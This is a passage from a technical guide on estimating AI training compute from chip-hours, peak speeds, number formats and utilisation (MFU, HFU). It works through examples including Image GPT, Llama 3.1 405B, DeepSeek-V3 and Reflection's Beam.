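Chips with the same name can have different peak speeds. The PCIe version of the H100, a card that fits into ordinary servers, has a BF16 peak of 756 × 10¹² FLOP/s without sparsity. Using the SXM version's peak instead makes the compute estimate 31% too high. If the developer does not specify the version, Epoch AI recommends assuming the faster, non-PCIe one for models trained on a server cluster.

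A third version, the H100 NVL, comes as a pair of cards. Nvidia's July 2023 data sheet lists a BF16 speed of 3,958 × 10¹², which is for both cards together, according to a footnote. The current product page lists 1,671 × 10¹² for one card, or about 835 × 10¹² without sparsity. Anyone who used the 2023 figure as the speed of one card without sparsity would overestimate that speed by a factor of 4.7.

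Blackwell GPUs are sold in several configurations. The name "GB200" can refer to one GPU or to a module with two, and it is also part of the name of a whole rack. The module, which Nvidia calls a superchip, also contains a conventional processor that contributes little to training.

| Product | GPUs | BF16 peak as printed, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Per GPU, without sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 GPU | 1 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
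| GB200 GPU | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| GB200 superchip | 2 | 10 | 2.5 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | 360 | 2.5 |

If a developer reports GPU-hours and the estimator uses the superchip's listed speed, the result is four times too high, because that speed covers two GPUs and assumes sparsity, each of which doubles it. If the developer counts superchips and the estimator uses the speed of one GPU, the result is half what it should be. Each Blackwell GPU consists of two pieces of silicon, but Nvidia treats them as one GPU and its per-GPU figures cover both.

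Google's TPUs have caused the same confusion. A TPU v3 chip has two cores, and Google sold the chips on boards of four. Epoch AI's 2022 guide includes a table of average speeds to use when a paper does not name its chips. For FP16, the table lists 420 × 10¹² FLOP/s for both 2019 and 2020, which is exactly the speed Google advertised for a four-chip TPU v3 board. The 2021 average of 366 × 10¹² is also suspiciously high, since it exceeds the A100's peak of 312 × 10¹². Using these averages for a single chip could make an estimate several times too high.

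### Finding the number format

The number format changes a chip's peak speed but not how operations are counted. An FP8 multiplication and an FP32 multiplication each count as one FLOP. The European Commission requires developers to count all operations equally, and Epoch AI doesn't adjust for precision in its database. A run that uses FP8 instead of BF16 at the same utilisation therefore has twice the training compute per chip-hour. Erben and colleagues support equal counting because they expect precision to make only a marginal difference to a model's capabilities for the same number of operations.

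When a paper doesn't state the number format, the chip used can rule out some possibilities. According to Nvidia, its tensor cores gained FP16 support with Volta (the V100), BF16 and TF32 with Ampere (the A100), and FP8 with Hopper (the H100). Blackwell added NVFP4, a four-bit format. A training run on A100s therefore cannot have used FP8 tensor cores.

The training date and the developer are also clues to the number format. Epoch AI suggests assuming FP32 for models trained before 2019 and a 16-bit format for large models from companies, which have engineers to speed up training and a strong financial reason to do so. For academic work, it suggests assuming the software's default setting. Several PhD students told its researchers they made little effort to optimise their runs.

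PyTorch users have to turn on the feature that switches to FP16 on suitable chips, although the guide says the switch has been automatic since mid-2020. An academic paper from 2021 may therefore still describe an FP32 run.

For H100s and newer chips, the choice is usually between BF16 and FP8, whose peak speeds differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues described 16-bit training as the industry standard in 2025, at least among published models, and FP8 as promising. The format of the released weights doesn't reliably show which format was used in training, because developers can convert weights afterward.

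### Runs that mix formats

Most large runs use mixed precision, which usually means that matrix products take 16-bit inputs while sums and other small operations use FP32. In that case, the right peak speed to use is the chip's 16-bit tensor-core peak.

The calculation is harder if the matrix products themselves use different formats, as in DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained mostly in FP8. Suppose 80% of the operations on an H100 are in FP8 and 20% in BF16, with the same utilisation for both. The slower operations take up more than their share of the time, so the effective peak is

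1 ÷ (0.8 ÷ 1,979 + 0.2 ÷ 989) ≈ 1,650,

in units of 10¹² FLOP/s. Using the FP8 peak for the whole run would make the estimate 20% too high, and using the BF16 peak would make it 40% too low.

If the shares are unknown, Erben and colleagues recommend the peak of the smallest format. They accept that this may overestimate the total, which suits a regulator who doesn't want to miss a model above a threshold. For a best estimate, it makes more sense to calculate the result with both peaks and report the range.

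If a developer has published a utilisation figure, the estimator must multiply it by the same peak speed the developer used to calculate it. For example, if the developer divided the achieved speed by the BF16 peak, the estimator must use the BF16 peak, even if much of the run was in FP8.

### Image GPT

Image GPT is a family of transformers that OpenAI trained in 2020 to predict images pixel by pixel. OpenAI's *Image GPT* puts the training of one version, iGPT-L, at roughly 2,500 V100-days. Epoch AI uses it as a worked example. The source doesn't state the number format, so Epoch AI assumes FP16 because a major company trained the model in 2020. With a peak of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s and a utilisation of 0.3, the result is

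2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The V100 does not support structured sparsity, so that particular error cannot occur. Several others can:

| Reading | Result, FLOP | Compared with 8.1 × 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 on tensor cores, SXM version | 8.1 × 10²¹ | — |
| PCIe version (112 × 10¹² FLOP/s) | 7.3 × 10²¹ | 10% lower |
| FP16 on ordinary cores (31.4 × 10¹²) | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 4 times lower |
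| FP32 on ordinary cores (15.7 × 10¹²) | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 8 times lower |
| The 2,500 days cover four equally long runs | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 4 times lower |
| Utilisation left out | 2.7 × 10²² | 3.3 times higher |

Operation counting suggests that one of the lower results is closer to the truth. *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (Chen, Radford and colleagues) describes iGPT-L as a model with 1.36 billion parameters, trained for one million steps of 128 images each, with every pixel as a token. Including causal attention, the count is 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP for images of 32 × 32 pixels and 2.7 × 10²¹ for 48 × 48. OpenAI trained the model at both sizes and doesn't specify which one took 2,500 V100-days. The textbook answer is three to seven times too high for a single run, depending on the image size.

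FP32 training would explain the smaller count almost exactly, but other explanations are possible. Chen and colleagues tried one learning rate after another until the final result got worse, and the 2,500 days may include all of those attempts. They also mention 2,048 TPU cores, so they may have converted the V100-days figure from time on other hardware. The chips may also have run at much less than 30% of their peak.

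### Med-BERT

Med-BERT is a model that predicts diseases from patients' records. According to Epoch AI, its developers trained it for a week on one V100 but didn't report the precision or whether they used tensor cores. At a utilisation of 0.3, the estimate for FP16 is 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with tensor cores and 5.7 × 10¹⁸ without them. These differ by a factor of 4, which is the uncertainty Epoch AI gives. The estimate for FP32 on ordinary cores is 2.8 × 10¹⁸, a factor of 8 below the tensor-core estimate, although utilisation would probably be higher at the lower peak speed.

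The model's size makes the highest figure unlikely. *Med-BERT* reports about 17 million parameters and a vocabulary of 82,000 diagnosis codes. Even if every parameter were in the vocabulary table, the model's width would be at most about 207. Matrices that narrow rarely use tensor cores fully, so a run on tensor cores would probably have fallen well short of 30% utilisation.

### The Commission's Model B

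The European Commission's guidelines use an unnamed image generator, Model B, to illustrate the hardware method. Its model card reports 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 × 10¹² FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50%, which gives

200,000 × 3,600 × (300 × 10¹²) × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP.

The guidelines round this to 10²³, which is the EU's lower threshold. They also round the peak speed. The A100's actual peak of 312 × 10¹² operations per second gives 1.12 × 10²³.

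Larger mistakes would put the model clearly on one side of the threshold. Using the A100's BF16 speed with sparsity, 624 × 10¹² FLOP per second, would double the total to 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and using its ordinary FP32 speed, 19.5 × 10¹² FLOP per second, would reduce it to 7.0 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Even with the correct peak of 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s, the result depends on the utilisation and on how many of the 200,000 hours went to the training run, which the Commission's example doesn't show. The model exceeds 10²³ FLOP only if utilisation was above about 45%. The Commission's figure of 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP would fall below that threshold if a tenth of the hours went to evaluations or failed runs.

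## How much of the peak speed is achieved

Utilisation, the last factor in a hardware-time estimate, is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Published figures for large language models range from below 20% to nearly 60%. Part of this range reflects real differences in utilisation, and the rest arises because developers count operations, time and peak speed differently.

### Model FLOP utilisation

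Most developers now report model FLOP utilisation (MFU):

MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP/s.

The FLOP per token are the operations that the model's mathematics requires for a forward and a backward pass. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) works them out for a model with 8 billion parameters and a context of 8,192 tokens. The parameters take 45.0 × 10⁹ FLOP and attention takes 12.9 × 10⁹, for a total of 57.9 × 10⁹. A GB200 GPU has a BF16 peak of 2,500 teraFLOP/s. If it processed 20,000 tokens of this model per second, the MFU would be

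20,000 × (57.9 × 10⁹) ÷ (2,500 × 10¹²) = 46%.

That attention figure is the full count. The same speed gives an MFU of 41% with the causal count and 36% without attention. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves attention out. It describes Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active.

With long texts, the calculated share of peak speed depends far more on the formula used to count operations than on the speed of the chips. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) includes a test of Qwen3-235B on GB300 GPUs with a context of 131,072 tokens. Each GPU processed 1,556 tokens per second, which Nvidia counts as 1,150 teraFLOP/s. That is 51% of 2,250 teraFLOP/s, the BF16 peak that Reflection uses for its GB300s. Counting only six FLOP per token for each of the 22 billion active parameters, which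 leaves out attention, gives 205 teraFLOP/s, or 9%. Reflection's figures for long texts, 13.7% at 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000, also leave out attention, so they understate how much arithmetic the chips were doing.

Some tools also measure time differently. The TPU version of *CCL-Bench 1.0* divides the operations by only the time the chips spent on them, excluding the rest of the run. If utilisation measured this way is 50% but the chips are idle for a fifth of the run, utilisation over the whole run is 40%.

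The percentage also depends on which peak is used. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering language models' training data, reports an average of 558 teraFLOP/s on H100s. That is 56% of Nvidia's peak of 989, but the paper also gives 70%, relative to an "achievable" peak of 794.5. Multiplying the 70% by Nvidia's peak would make a compute estimate about a quarter too high.

Developers often calculate the MFU of low-precision training from the BF16 peak. *Format-Aware Fusion* does this for FP4 training, although the FP4 peak is four times higher, and explains that the result measures effective speed rather than how fully the run uses the FP4 circuits. A run at 15% of the FP4 peak therefore has an MFU of 60%.

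### Recomputation and hardware FLOP utilisation

Developers often save memory by discarding the forward pass's intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2N FLOP per token, raising the total from 6N to 8N.

Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) includes the forward-pass operations that chips repeat to save memory, and model FLOP utilisation (MFU) does not. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, a run with an MFU of 36% has an HFU of 48%, and using HFU by mistake makes the compute estimate a third too high. If they repeat only half of the forward pass, the estimate is 17% too high.

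Google introduced MFU in its 2022 paper on the language model PaLM. The paper reports an MFU of 46.2% for PaLM's training and an HFU of 57.8%, which is a quarter higher.

Recomputation can raise HFU while slowing down training. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) trained the same mixture-of-experts model on four B300 GPUs with and without it. Recomputing every layer cut peak memory from 103 to 77 GiB, but speed fell by 21%, from 54,680 to 43,220 tokens per second per GPU, and MFU fell by the same proportion. If the GPUs repeated the entire forward pass, they did a third more arithmetic per token, so HFU rose by about 5%.

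When a developer reports only a speed in FLOP/s, dividing it by the tokens processed per second gives the FLOP per token, which can show whether the speed includes repeated operations. Nvidia's benchmarks of DeepSeek-V3 come to 2.61 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token on both H100s and GB200s, although the H100 run repeated many more operations. Nvidia's speeds therefore evidently exclude repeated operations, so dividing them by the peak gives MFU.

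### The "GPU utilisation" in monitoring tools

Monitoring tools such as Nvidia's nvidia-smi display a percentage called GPU utilisation. It measures the share of time the chip is running any program, however little arithmetic the program does. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for data can show nearly 100%. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that when memory is the bottleneck, GPU utilisation may stay high while MFU drops. For a run with a GPU utilisation of 95% and an MFU of 35%, using GPU utilisation in place of MFU would make the compute estimate 2.7 times too high.

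The terms are easy to mix up, even in technical guidance. Erben and colleagues call the last factor in their formula "achieved GPU utilisation" and define it as a share of peak speed, but they list GPU utilisation logs and MFU as separate records that developers should keep. The European Commission does not specify whether its formula uses MFU, HFU or the percentage in monitoring tools. MFU fits best, because HFU counts repeated operations, which the Commission lets developers leave out, and the monitoring percentage does not measure arithmetic.

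### Why chips fall short of their peak

Memory bandwidth can limit a chip's speed, because the chip can only multiply numbers that have reached its processing circuits. According to *LatentMoE* (2026), a GB200 GPU reads 8 × 10¹² bytes per second from its memory, or 4 × 10¹² parameters in BF16. To reach 2,500 teraFLOP/s, it must do 625 FLOP with each parameter it reads. A forward pass takes two FLOP per parameter per token, so the chip must apply each parameter to about 310 tokens per read.

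Training batches usually contain many more than 310 tokens, but a mixture-of-experts model divides them among its experts. Qwen3-235B sends each token to eight of its 128 experts, so each expert receives a sixteenth of the tokens on average, and the chip needs about 5,000 tokens for each expert to receive 310.

Normalisation and other small operations also take time. Nvidia found that matrix products took about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B but less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3, which has many small experts. Even at full peak speed, the matrix products could not have brought utilisation above about 70% for Llama 3 405B or 50% for DeepSeek-V3.

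Recommendation models use an extremely small share of peak speed because they mostly look up vectors in huge tables. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured a recommendation model called RankMixer on A800 GPUs with a BF16 peak of 312 teraFLOP/s. Each GPU processed 8,192 samples in 107.5 milliseconds at 58.67 million FLOP per sample, which gives an MFU of 1.43%. Using Epoch AI's default of 0.4 for networks other than language models would overestimate this model's compute by a factor of 28.

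Utilisation depends partly on the shapes of the matrices, so two layers with the same number of operations can take different amounts of time. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, timed convolutional layers on an RTX 4090 graphics card. For the same operation count, layers with large inputs ran faster than layers with large filters, because the chip could do more of the work in parallel. Running time also jumped and oscillated as the layers grew, so a small change to a network's dimensions can noticeably change its utilisation.

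Chips in a cluster constantly exchange data, and mixture-of-experts models add to this by sending tokens to experts on other chips. Nvidia says this exchange can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time if developers don't optimise it. In Nvidia's benchmark, each group of 64 GPUs shared a full set of experts. With H100s, which have fast links only within servers of eight, such a group covers eight servers. With GB200s, it fits in one rack of 72 GPUs with fast links throughout. The main bottleneck on the GB200s was the CPUs, which could not issue instructions to the GPUs fast enough.

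DeepSeek trained on H800s, a version of the H100 whose link speed Nvidia cut from 900 to 400 GB/s to comply with regulations, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025).

Developers try to hide communication by doing arithmetic at the same time, but each can slow the other down. In one of Tao and colleagues' tests, sending tokens between experts took 14.8% of the time. Hiding all of it would have made training up to 17% faster, but the method they tried gained only 1% because of this slowdown.

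**Idle time in pipelines.** When a model is too large for one chip, developers often put its layers on several groups of chips in sequence. The later groups wait at the start of each batch and the earlier ones wait at the end. To shorten the wait, developers split the batch into parts that follow one another through the pipeline. With 8 groups and 64 equal parts, a batch takes 64 + 7 = 71 steps. Each group works for 64 of them, so it is idle about 10% of the time. With 16 parts, each group is idle about 30%.

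In a mixture-of-experts model, if many tokens go to the same expert, other chips have to wait for the one that holds it. Tao and colleagues measured their best speeds with random routing, which spreads tokens evenly. A model with 41 billion parameters ran 9% slower when the router learned where to send tokens. Nvidia also forced an even spread in its benchmarks, so both sets of figures are somewhat higher than real training would reach.

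**Failures.** Reflection pre-trained Beam on 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days and had to recover from interruptions 103 times. After a restart, speed typically took 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal level. MFU was 21% in steady operation but averaged 18% with these slow periods included. In addition, only 77% of the 21.9 days went to training steps that Reflection kept. The useful work over the whole period therefore came to

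0.18 × 0.77 = 14% of peak.

Applying the steady 21% to all 21.9 days would make the estimate about 50% too high. These losses are far larger than the 1% that Erben and colleagues cite for Llama 3. Much of the lost time seems to have been avoidable, since the useful share of time rose from 73% to 92% after Reflection relaunched the run with fixes.

### Measured values

Early estimates relied on rough assumptions, such as the 33% that OpenAI used in 2018. Epoch AI's guide lists 25% for GPT-3 and 43% to 52% for the models in the 2021 Megatron-LM paper. The Megatron-LM formula counts a repeated forward pass, so its percentages are hardware FLOP utilization (HFU). Multiplying them by three quarters removes that pass and gives a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of about 32% to 39%, which is much closer to GPT-3's 25%.

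*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) cites an MFU of 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s. The 56% in *Deep Ignorance* is higher, but that training used 128 GPUs, while Meta used 16,384 for its largest model, and small runs lose less time to communication between GPUs. On a single older P100 GPU, Hobbhahn measured utilization of 30% to 75% for most of the image-recognition networks tested.

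The table adds figures for recent mixture-of-experts models and Blackwell chips. For FP8 runs, it shows the achieved speed as a share of the BF16 peak and as a share of the FP8 peak, which is twice the BF16 peak.

| Model | Chip | Format | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of FP8 peak | Source and definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM models (2021) | A100 | FP16 | 43–52% | — | Epoch AI; HFU |
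| PaLM (2022) | TPU v4 | BF16 | 46% | — | Google; MFU |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | H100 | BF16 | 38–43% | — | Wani and colleagues; MFU |
| *Deep Ignorance* models (2025) | H100 | BF16 | 56% | — | *Deep Ignorance*; MFU |
| Qwen3-235B | H100 | BF16 | 32% | — | Nvidia; MFU, benchmark |
| Qwen3-235B | GB200 | BF16 | 30% | — | Same |
| Qwen3-235B | GB200 | FP8 | 37% | 18% | Same |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H100 | FP8 | 37% | 19% | Same |
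| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200 | BF16 | 34% | — | Same |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200 | FP8 | 42% | 21% | Same |
| Olmo-core models, 13 to 296 billion parameters | B300 | BF16 | 34–40% | — | Tao and colleagues; MFU, best speeds |
| Olmo-core model, 1.2 trillion parameters | B300 | FP8 | 38% | 19% | Same |
| Beam | GB300 | BF16 | 21% steady, 18% average | — | Reflection; MFU without attention, real run |
| RankMixer | A800 | BF16 | 1.4% | — | *EvoSkillRec*; MFU |

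The FP8 rows show that lower precision raises actual training speed much less than it raises the peak speed listed on data sheets. On GB200s, switching DeepSeek-V3 from BF16 to FP8 doubled the peak but raised the actual speed by only 22%, so utilisation fell from 34% to 21%. Assuming 34% utilisation for the FP8 run would make the compute estimate about 60% too high.

Newer chips don't necessarily have higher or lower utilisation. For DeepSeek-V3 in FP8, a GB200 processed almost three times as many tokens per second as an H100, but its peak speed is also about two and a half times as high, so utilisation was nearly the same.

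Benchmark figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average. Tao and colleagues, for example, report the highest speed they saw for each model. When they ran one configuration three times with identical settings, they got 855, 781 and 740 teraFLOP/s, or 38%, 35% and 33% of the peak. They suspected problems with the computing environment but did not find the cause.

### What to assume for pre-training

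If a developer hasn't reported utilisation, the estimator has to assume a value. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large distributed training runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% for language models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also published by Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume only 15% to 35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning.

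Denain and Wu chose their lower range for the two companies they studied, MiniMax and Z.ai, not as a general revision. Both companies are Chinese, and Denain and Wu assumed that they trained on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower connections between chips. The lower range also suits recent mixture-of-experts models on other chips. In BF16, the tuned benchmarks in the table reach 30% to 40%, and Beam, the only full production run among the recent models, averaged 18%. For a dense model such as Llama 3.1, 30% to 50% still seems right.

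These ranges apply to final training runs. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less fully because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If the reported chip-hours cover a whole project, average utilisation is probably lower than in the final run.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually achieves lower utilisation than pre-training because the model has to generate text. In pre-training, a chip reads a parameter from memory and applies it to thousands of tokens at once. When generating text, the model can't start on a token until it has finished the one before, so the chip has to read the parameters from memory again at every step, as *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* explains.

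Suppose a GB200 generates a single answer in BF16. Each parameter takes two bytes and contributes two FLOP, so reading 8 × 10¹² bytes per second allows only 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 0.3% of the peak. Generating 64 answers together raises the limit to 20%, since the chip can use each parameter it reads for all of them. Reaching the peak would take about 310 simultaneous answers, and many more for a mixture-of-experts model. But the chip must also store and read the keys and values of each answer's earlier tokens, which uses memory and limits how many answers it can handle at once.

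Answers also differ in length, so chips that finish early may have to wait. Nvidia says the longest answer in a batch may have 128,000 tokens or more, while the average is often a quarter to half of the maximum. If training and generation share the same chips, the software has to keep moving one out of memory to make room for the other.

Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text, but 1% to 10% in their appendix. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are 10% and about 3%, so the choice of range can change an estimate by a factor of about three.

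Reflection's main reinforcement learning campaign for Beam used about 10,500 GB300s for about four weeks. At peak BF16 speed, those chips could have done 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time.

| Assumed utilisation | Reinforcement learning compute, FLOP |
|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 2.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1% to 10% | 5.7 × 10²³ to 5.7 × 10²⁴ |

Beam's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Reinforcement learning used from a sixth of that to more than three times as much, depending on the share of peak speed assumed. At 20% of peak, reinforcement learning alone would put Beam above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

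How Reflection divided its chips helps narrow this down. It used 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs for generation for every GPU used for training. If it trained once on every generated token, generation took 2N of the 8N FLOP per token but about 80% of the chips, so average utilisation across all the chips would be only 21% to 27% of the level on the training chips. If the training chips ran at 20% utilisation, the average was 4% to 5%, or 5% to 7% if Reflection discarded half of the generated tokens. The compute would then be between 2 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly as much as pre-training. The 20% is an assumption, and a lower value is plausible because the training involved long texts.

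### Why a reported MFU is not independent evidence

Multiplying a developer's published MFU by the chips, time and peak looks like a hardware-time estimate. But the developer calculated the MFU from an operation count, and the multiplication simply reverses that calculation:

chips × time × peak × MFU = tokens per second × time × FLOP per token = D × FLOP per token.

The number of chips and the peak speed cancel out, which leaves the operation count, with 6N or a more detailed formula as the FLOP per token.

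For Beam's pre-training, the hardware formula gives

6,144 × (21.9 × 86,400) × (2,250 × 10¹²) × 0.18 × 0.77 = 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

and the 6ND rule gives

6 × (23.4 × 10⁹) × (23.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The results differ by less than 10%, so Reflection's figures for chips, time, speed and tokens are consistent with one another. The agreement can't confirm the number of active parameters or the decision to leave out attention, because both calculations use them. If the true number of active parameters were a quarter lower, both results would be a third too high but still agree.

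An error in the formula a training program uses to count operations carries over to the estimate in the same way. For the model with Mamba layers whose operations Megatron-LM miscounted, an estimate based on the reported MFU would have been at least 57% too high, and a count using the same faulty formula would have matched that estimate.

Hardware counters provide a real check, but outsiders rarely have access to them. An outsider can instead assume a utilisation based on similar models, which is less precise but does not depend on the developer's count for the model being estimated.

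## Checking one route against the other

Anyone who knows both a model's operation count and its chip-hours can calculate utilisation instead of assuming it. This implied utilisation is the operation count divided by the most the chips could have done in the reported time:

implied utilisation = operation count ÷ (chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s).

An implied MFU close to what similar runs achieve suggests that none of the inputs contains a large error. An unusual MFU means an input is wrong, the count and the chip-hours cover different work, or the run was unusually fast or slow. The count has to come from the parameters and tokens, because a count calculated from the developer's MFU would just give the same MFU again.

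### What an odd result suggests

| Implied utilisation | What it suggests | Common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100% | The count is too high, or the peak or chip-hours are too low | Using a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters; counting tokens twice; using the peak of the ordinary cores instead of the tensor cores; hours for only part of the run |
| 60% to 100% | The same, by a smaller factor | Using the BF16 peak for an FP8 run; including repeated operations in the count |
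| 15% to 60% | Nothing unusual | — |
| 5% to 15% | The count may be too low, or the peak or chip-hours too high | Using a peak that assumes sparsity; failed runs and experiments in the chip-hours; long interruptions |
| Below 5% | Operations are probably missing from the count | Leaving out text generation or self-play; counting reused parameters only once; a model that mostly looks up data |

The size of the discrepancy suggests its cause. If the implied utilization is half what was expected, the calculation may use the peak with sparsity or count each multiply-add as one operation instead of two. If it is 15 times too high on an H100, the calculation almost certainly uses the peak from the FP32 line of the data sheet.

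The same arithmetic can check a reported training speed. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two Swiss language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and reports 5,474 tokens per second per GPU for one stage of training. At that speed, the larger model would need 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per GPU, more than twice the chip's peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s. The speed must therefore belong to the smaller model, at a utilisation of 27%.

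An implied utilisation slightly above 100% can be correct, because data sheets can understate what a chip can do. *LLMQ* (2025), which presents training software for consumer graphics cards, timed a large matrix product at up to 108% of the stated peak on an RTX 5060 Ti and about 103% on an RTX 4090. On an L40S, a similar test reached only 270 of the advertised 362 teraFLOP/s. *Deep Ignorance* puts the "achievable" speed of the H100 at 80% of its peak, so an implied utilisation of 90% on that chip points to an error, as 110% would.

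Comparing implied utilisation with the reported figure can also show which definition of utilisation a developer used. *Deep Ignorance* reports an MFU of 56% and about 15,600 H100-hours for training one model. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, so the 6ND rule implies a utilisation of 41%. The reported figure is 1.37 times as high, close to the factor of 1.33 expected if the forward pass was repeated. The 56% is therefore probably HFU, although the paper labels it MFU.

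### Implied utilisation of five models

| Model | Operation count, FLOP | Chip-hours | Peak, 10¹² FLOP/s | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Transformer (2017) | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 672 (P100) | 9.5 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.79 × 10²⁵ | 30.8 million (H100) | 989 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16-bit peak | 3.29 × 10²⁴ | 2.66 million (H800) | 989 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit peak | 3.29 × 10²⁴ | 2.66 million (H800) | 1,979 | 17% |
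| Apertus 70B, main run only | 6.74 × 10²⁴ | 6 million (GH200) | 989 | 32% |
| Apertus 70B, with overheads | 6.74 × 10²⁴ | 8.8 million (GH200) | 989 | 21% |
| Beam | 3.34 × 10²⁴ | 3.23 million (GB300) | 2,250 | 13% |

### The large Transformer of 2017

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, estimates training compute by multiplying the training time, the number of GPUs and the "sustained" speed of each GPU. Its larger model took 3.5 days on eight P100s, and the paper assumes 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s for each:

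8 × (3.5 × 86,400) × (9.5 × 10¹²) = 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The 6ND count for the same model is 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 42% of the paper's figure. The paper's "sustained" speed is close to the P100's peak, so its formula does not account for utilisation and its result is about 2.4 times too high. The implied utilisation is 42% at the paper's speed, or 37% if Nvidia's FP32 peak for the server version of the P100, 10.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, is used instead. Either value is plausible for a single server with eight GPUs.

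The check would not have caught the attention error in the layer-by-layer count in Epoch AI's guide. That count, 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, implies a utilisation of 30%, which is the value the guide suggests assuming for large language models. Normal values range from 15% to 60%, so an error of a quarter is too small to stand out.

A doubled token count would have been easier to notice. Each batch contained about 25,000 source-language tokens and about 25,000 target-language tokens, but each token goes through only the encoder or the decoder. Using all 50,000 in the 6ND rule would therefore double the estimate to 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and imply a utilisation of 83%, far above what training runs normally achieve.

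### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's model card gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model. At peak speed, the chips could have done

(30.84 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) = 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP

in that time. The 6ND count is 35% of this, while Meta reported an MFU of 38% to 43%. Multiplying the chips' maximum by the reported range would give 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10% to 25% above the 6ND count.

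Part of the gap comes from attention. Meta measured the 38% on texts of 131,072 tokens, where the full attention count adds 134% to the work the 6ND rule covers. If the 38% left out attention, the chips would have run at 89% of their peak by the full count, or 63% by the causal count. But 89% is above the H100's practical limit, and 63% is far higher than the 41% Meta measured with short texts on the same number of chips. Meta's figures therefore almost certainly include attention, so a fair comparison should count it too.

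| Operation count | FLOP | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 3.79 × 10²⁵ | 35% |
| With causal attention | 4.07 × 10²⁵ | 37% |
| With full attention | 4.35 × 10²⁵ | 40% |

Both counts with attention are upper estimates.

Lost time probably accounts for the rest. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which presents software for modelling AI infrastructure, treats Meta's range as already including slow chips and pauses to save the model. But Meta measured the range for particular configurations while training was running, and the GPU-hours may also cover restarts after failures. Meta reports an effective training time of more than 90% over one 54-day period. At 90%, an MFU of 41% falls to 37%, which matches the implied utilisation with causal attention. Erben and colleagues cite a loss of only 1% from failures. If that is right, attention would have to explain more of the gap. The disclosed figures are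 consistent with both explanations, so we can't tell from them how much lost time and attention each contributed.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2.664 million H800-hours. Erben and colleagues put the cluster at 2,048 chips, so the run should have lasted

2,664,000 ÷ 2,048 = 1,301 hours,

or 54 days. DeepSeek's own description, less than two months, agrees with this.

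The 6ND rule gives 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training. This is 35% of what the chips could have done at their BF16 peak, or 17% at their FP8 peak. DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the matrix products, so 17% is closer to the true share of peak speed. A reader couldn't infer the number format from these percentages, because 35% would be normal for a BF16 run and 17% for an FP8 run.

Without the token count, a hardware-time estimate would depend heavily on which peak was used. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the FP8 peak gives 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 73% too high, and the BF16 peak gives 2.8 × 10²⁴, which is 13% too low. The BF16 peak gives the better estimate, even though it is the less appropriate one, because the usual 30% comes from 16-bit runs.

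Nvidia's benchmarks of the same model, which use 2.61 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token (18% more than 6N), are a more demanding comparison. With that count, DeepSeek's run achieved about 41% of the BF16 peak, while Nvidia's tuned software reached 37% on H100s in FP8. DeepSeek's run was therefore about 10% faster per chip than the benchmark, even though H800s have slower links. This is surprising but possible, since DeepSeek wrote much of its training software for this model and these chips. It does not suggest that the hours or tokens are badly wrong.

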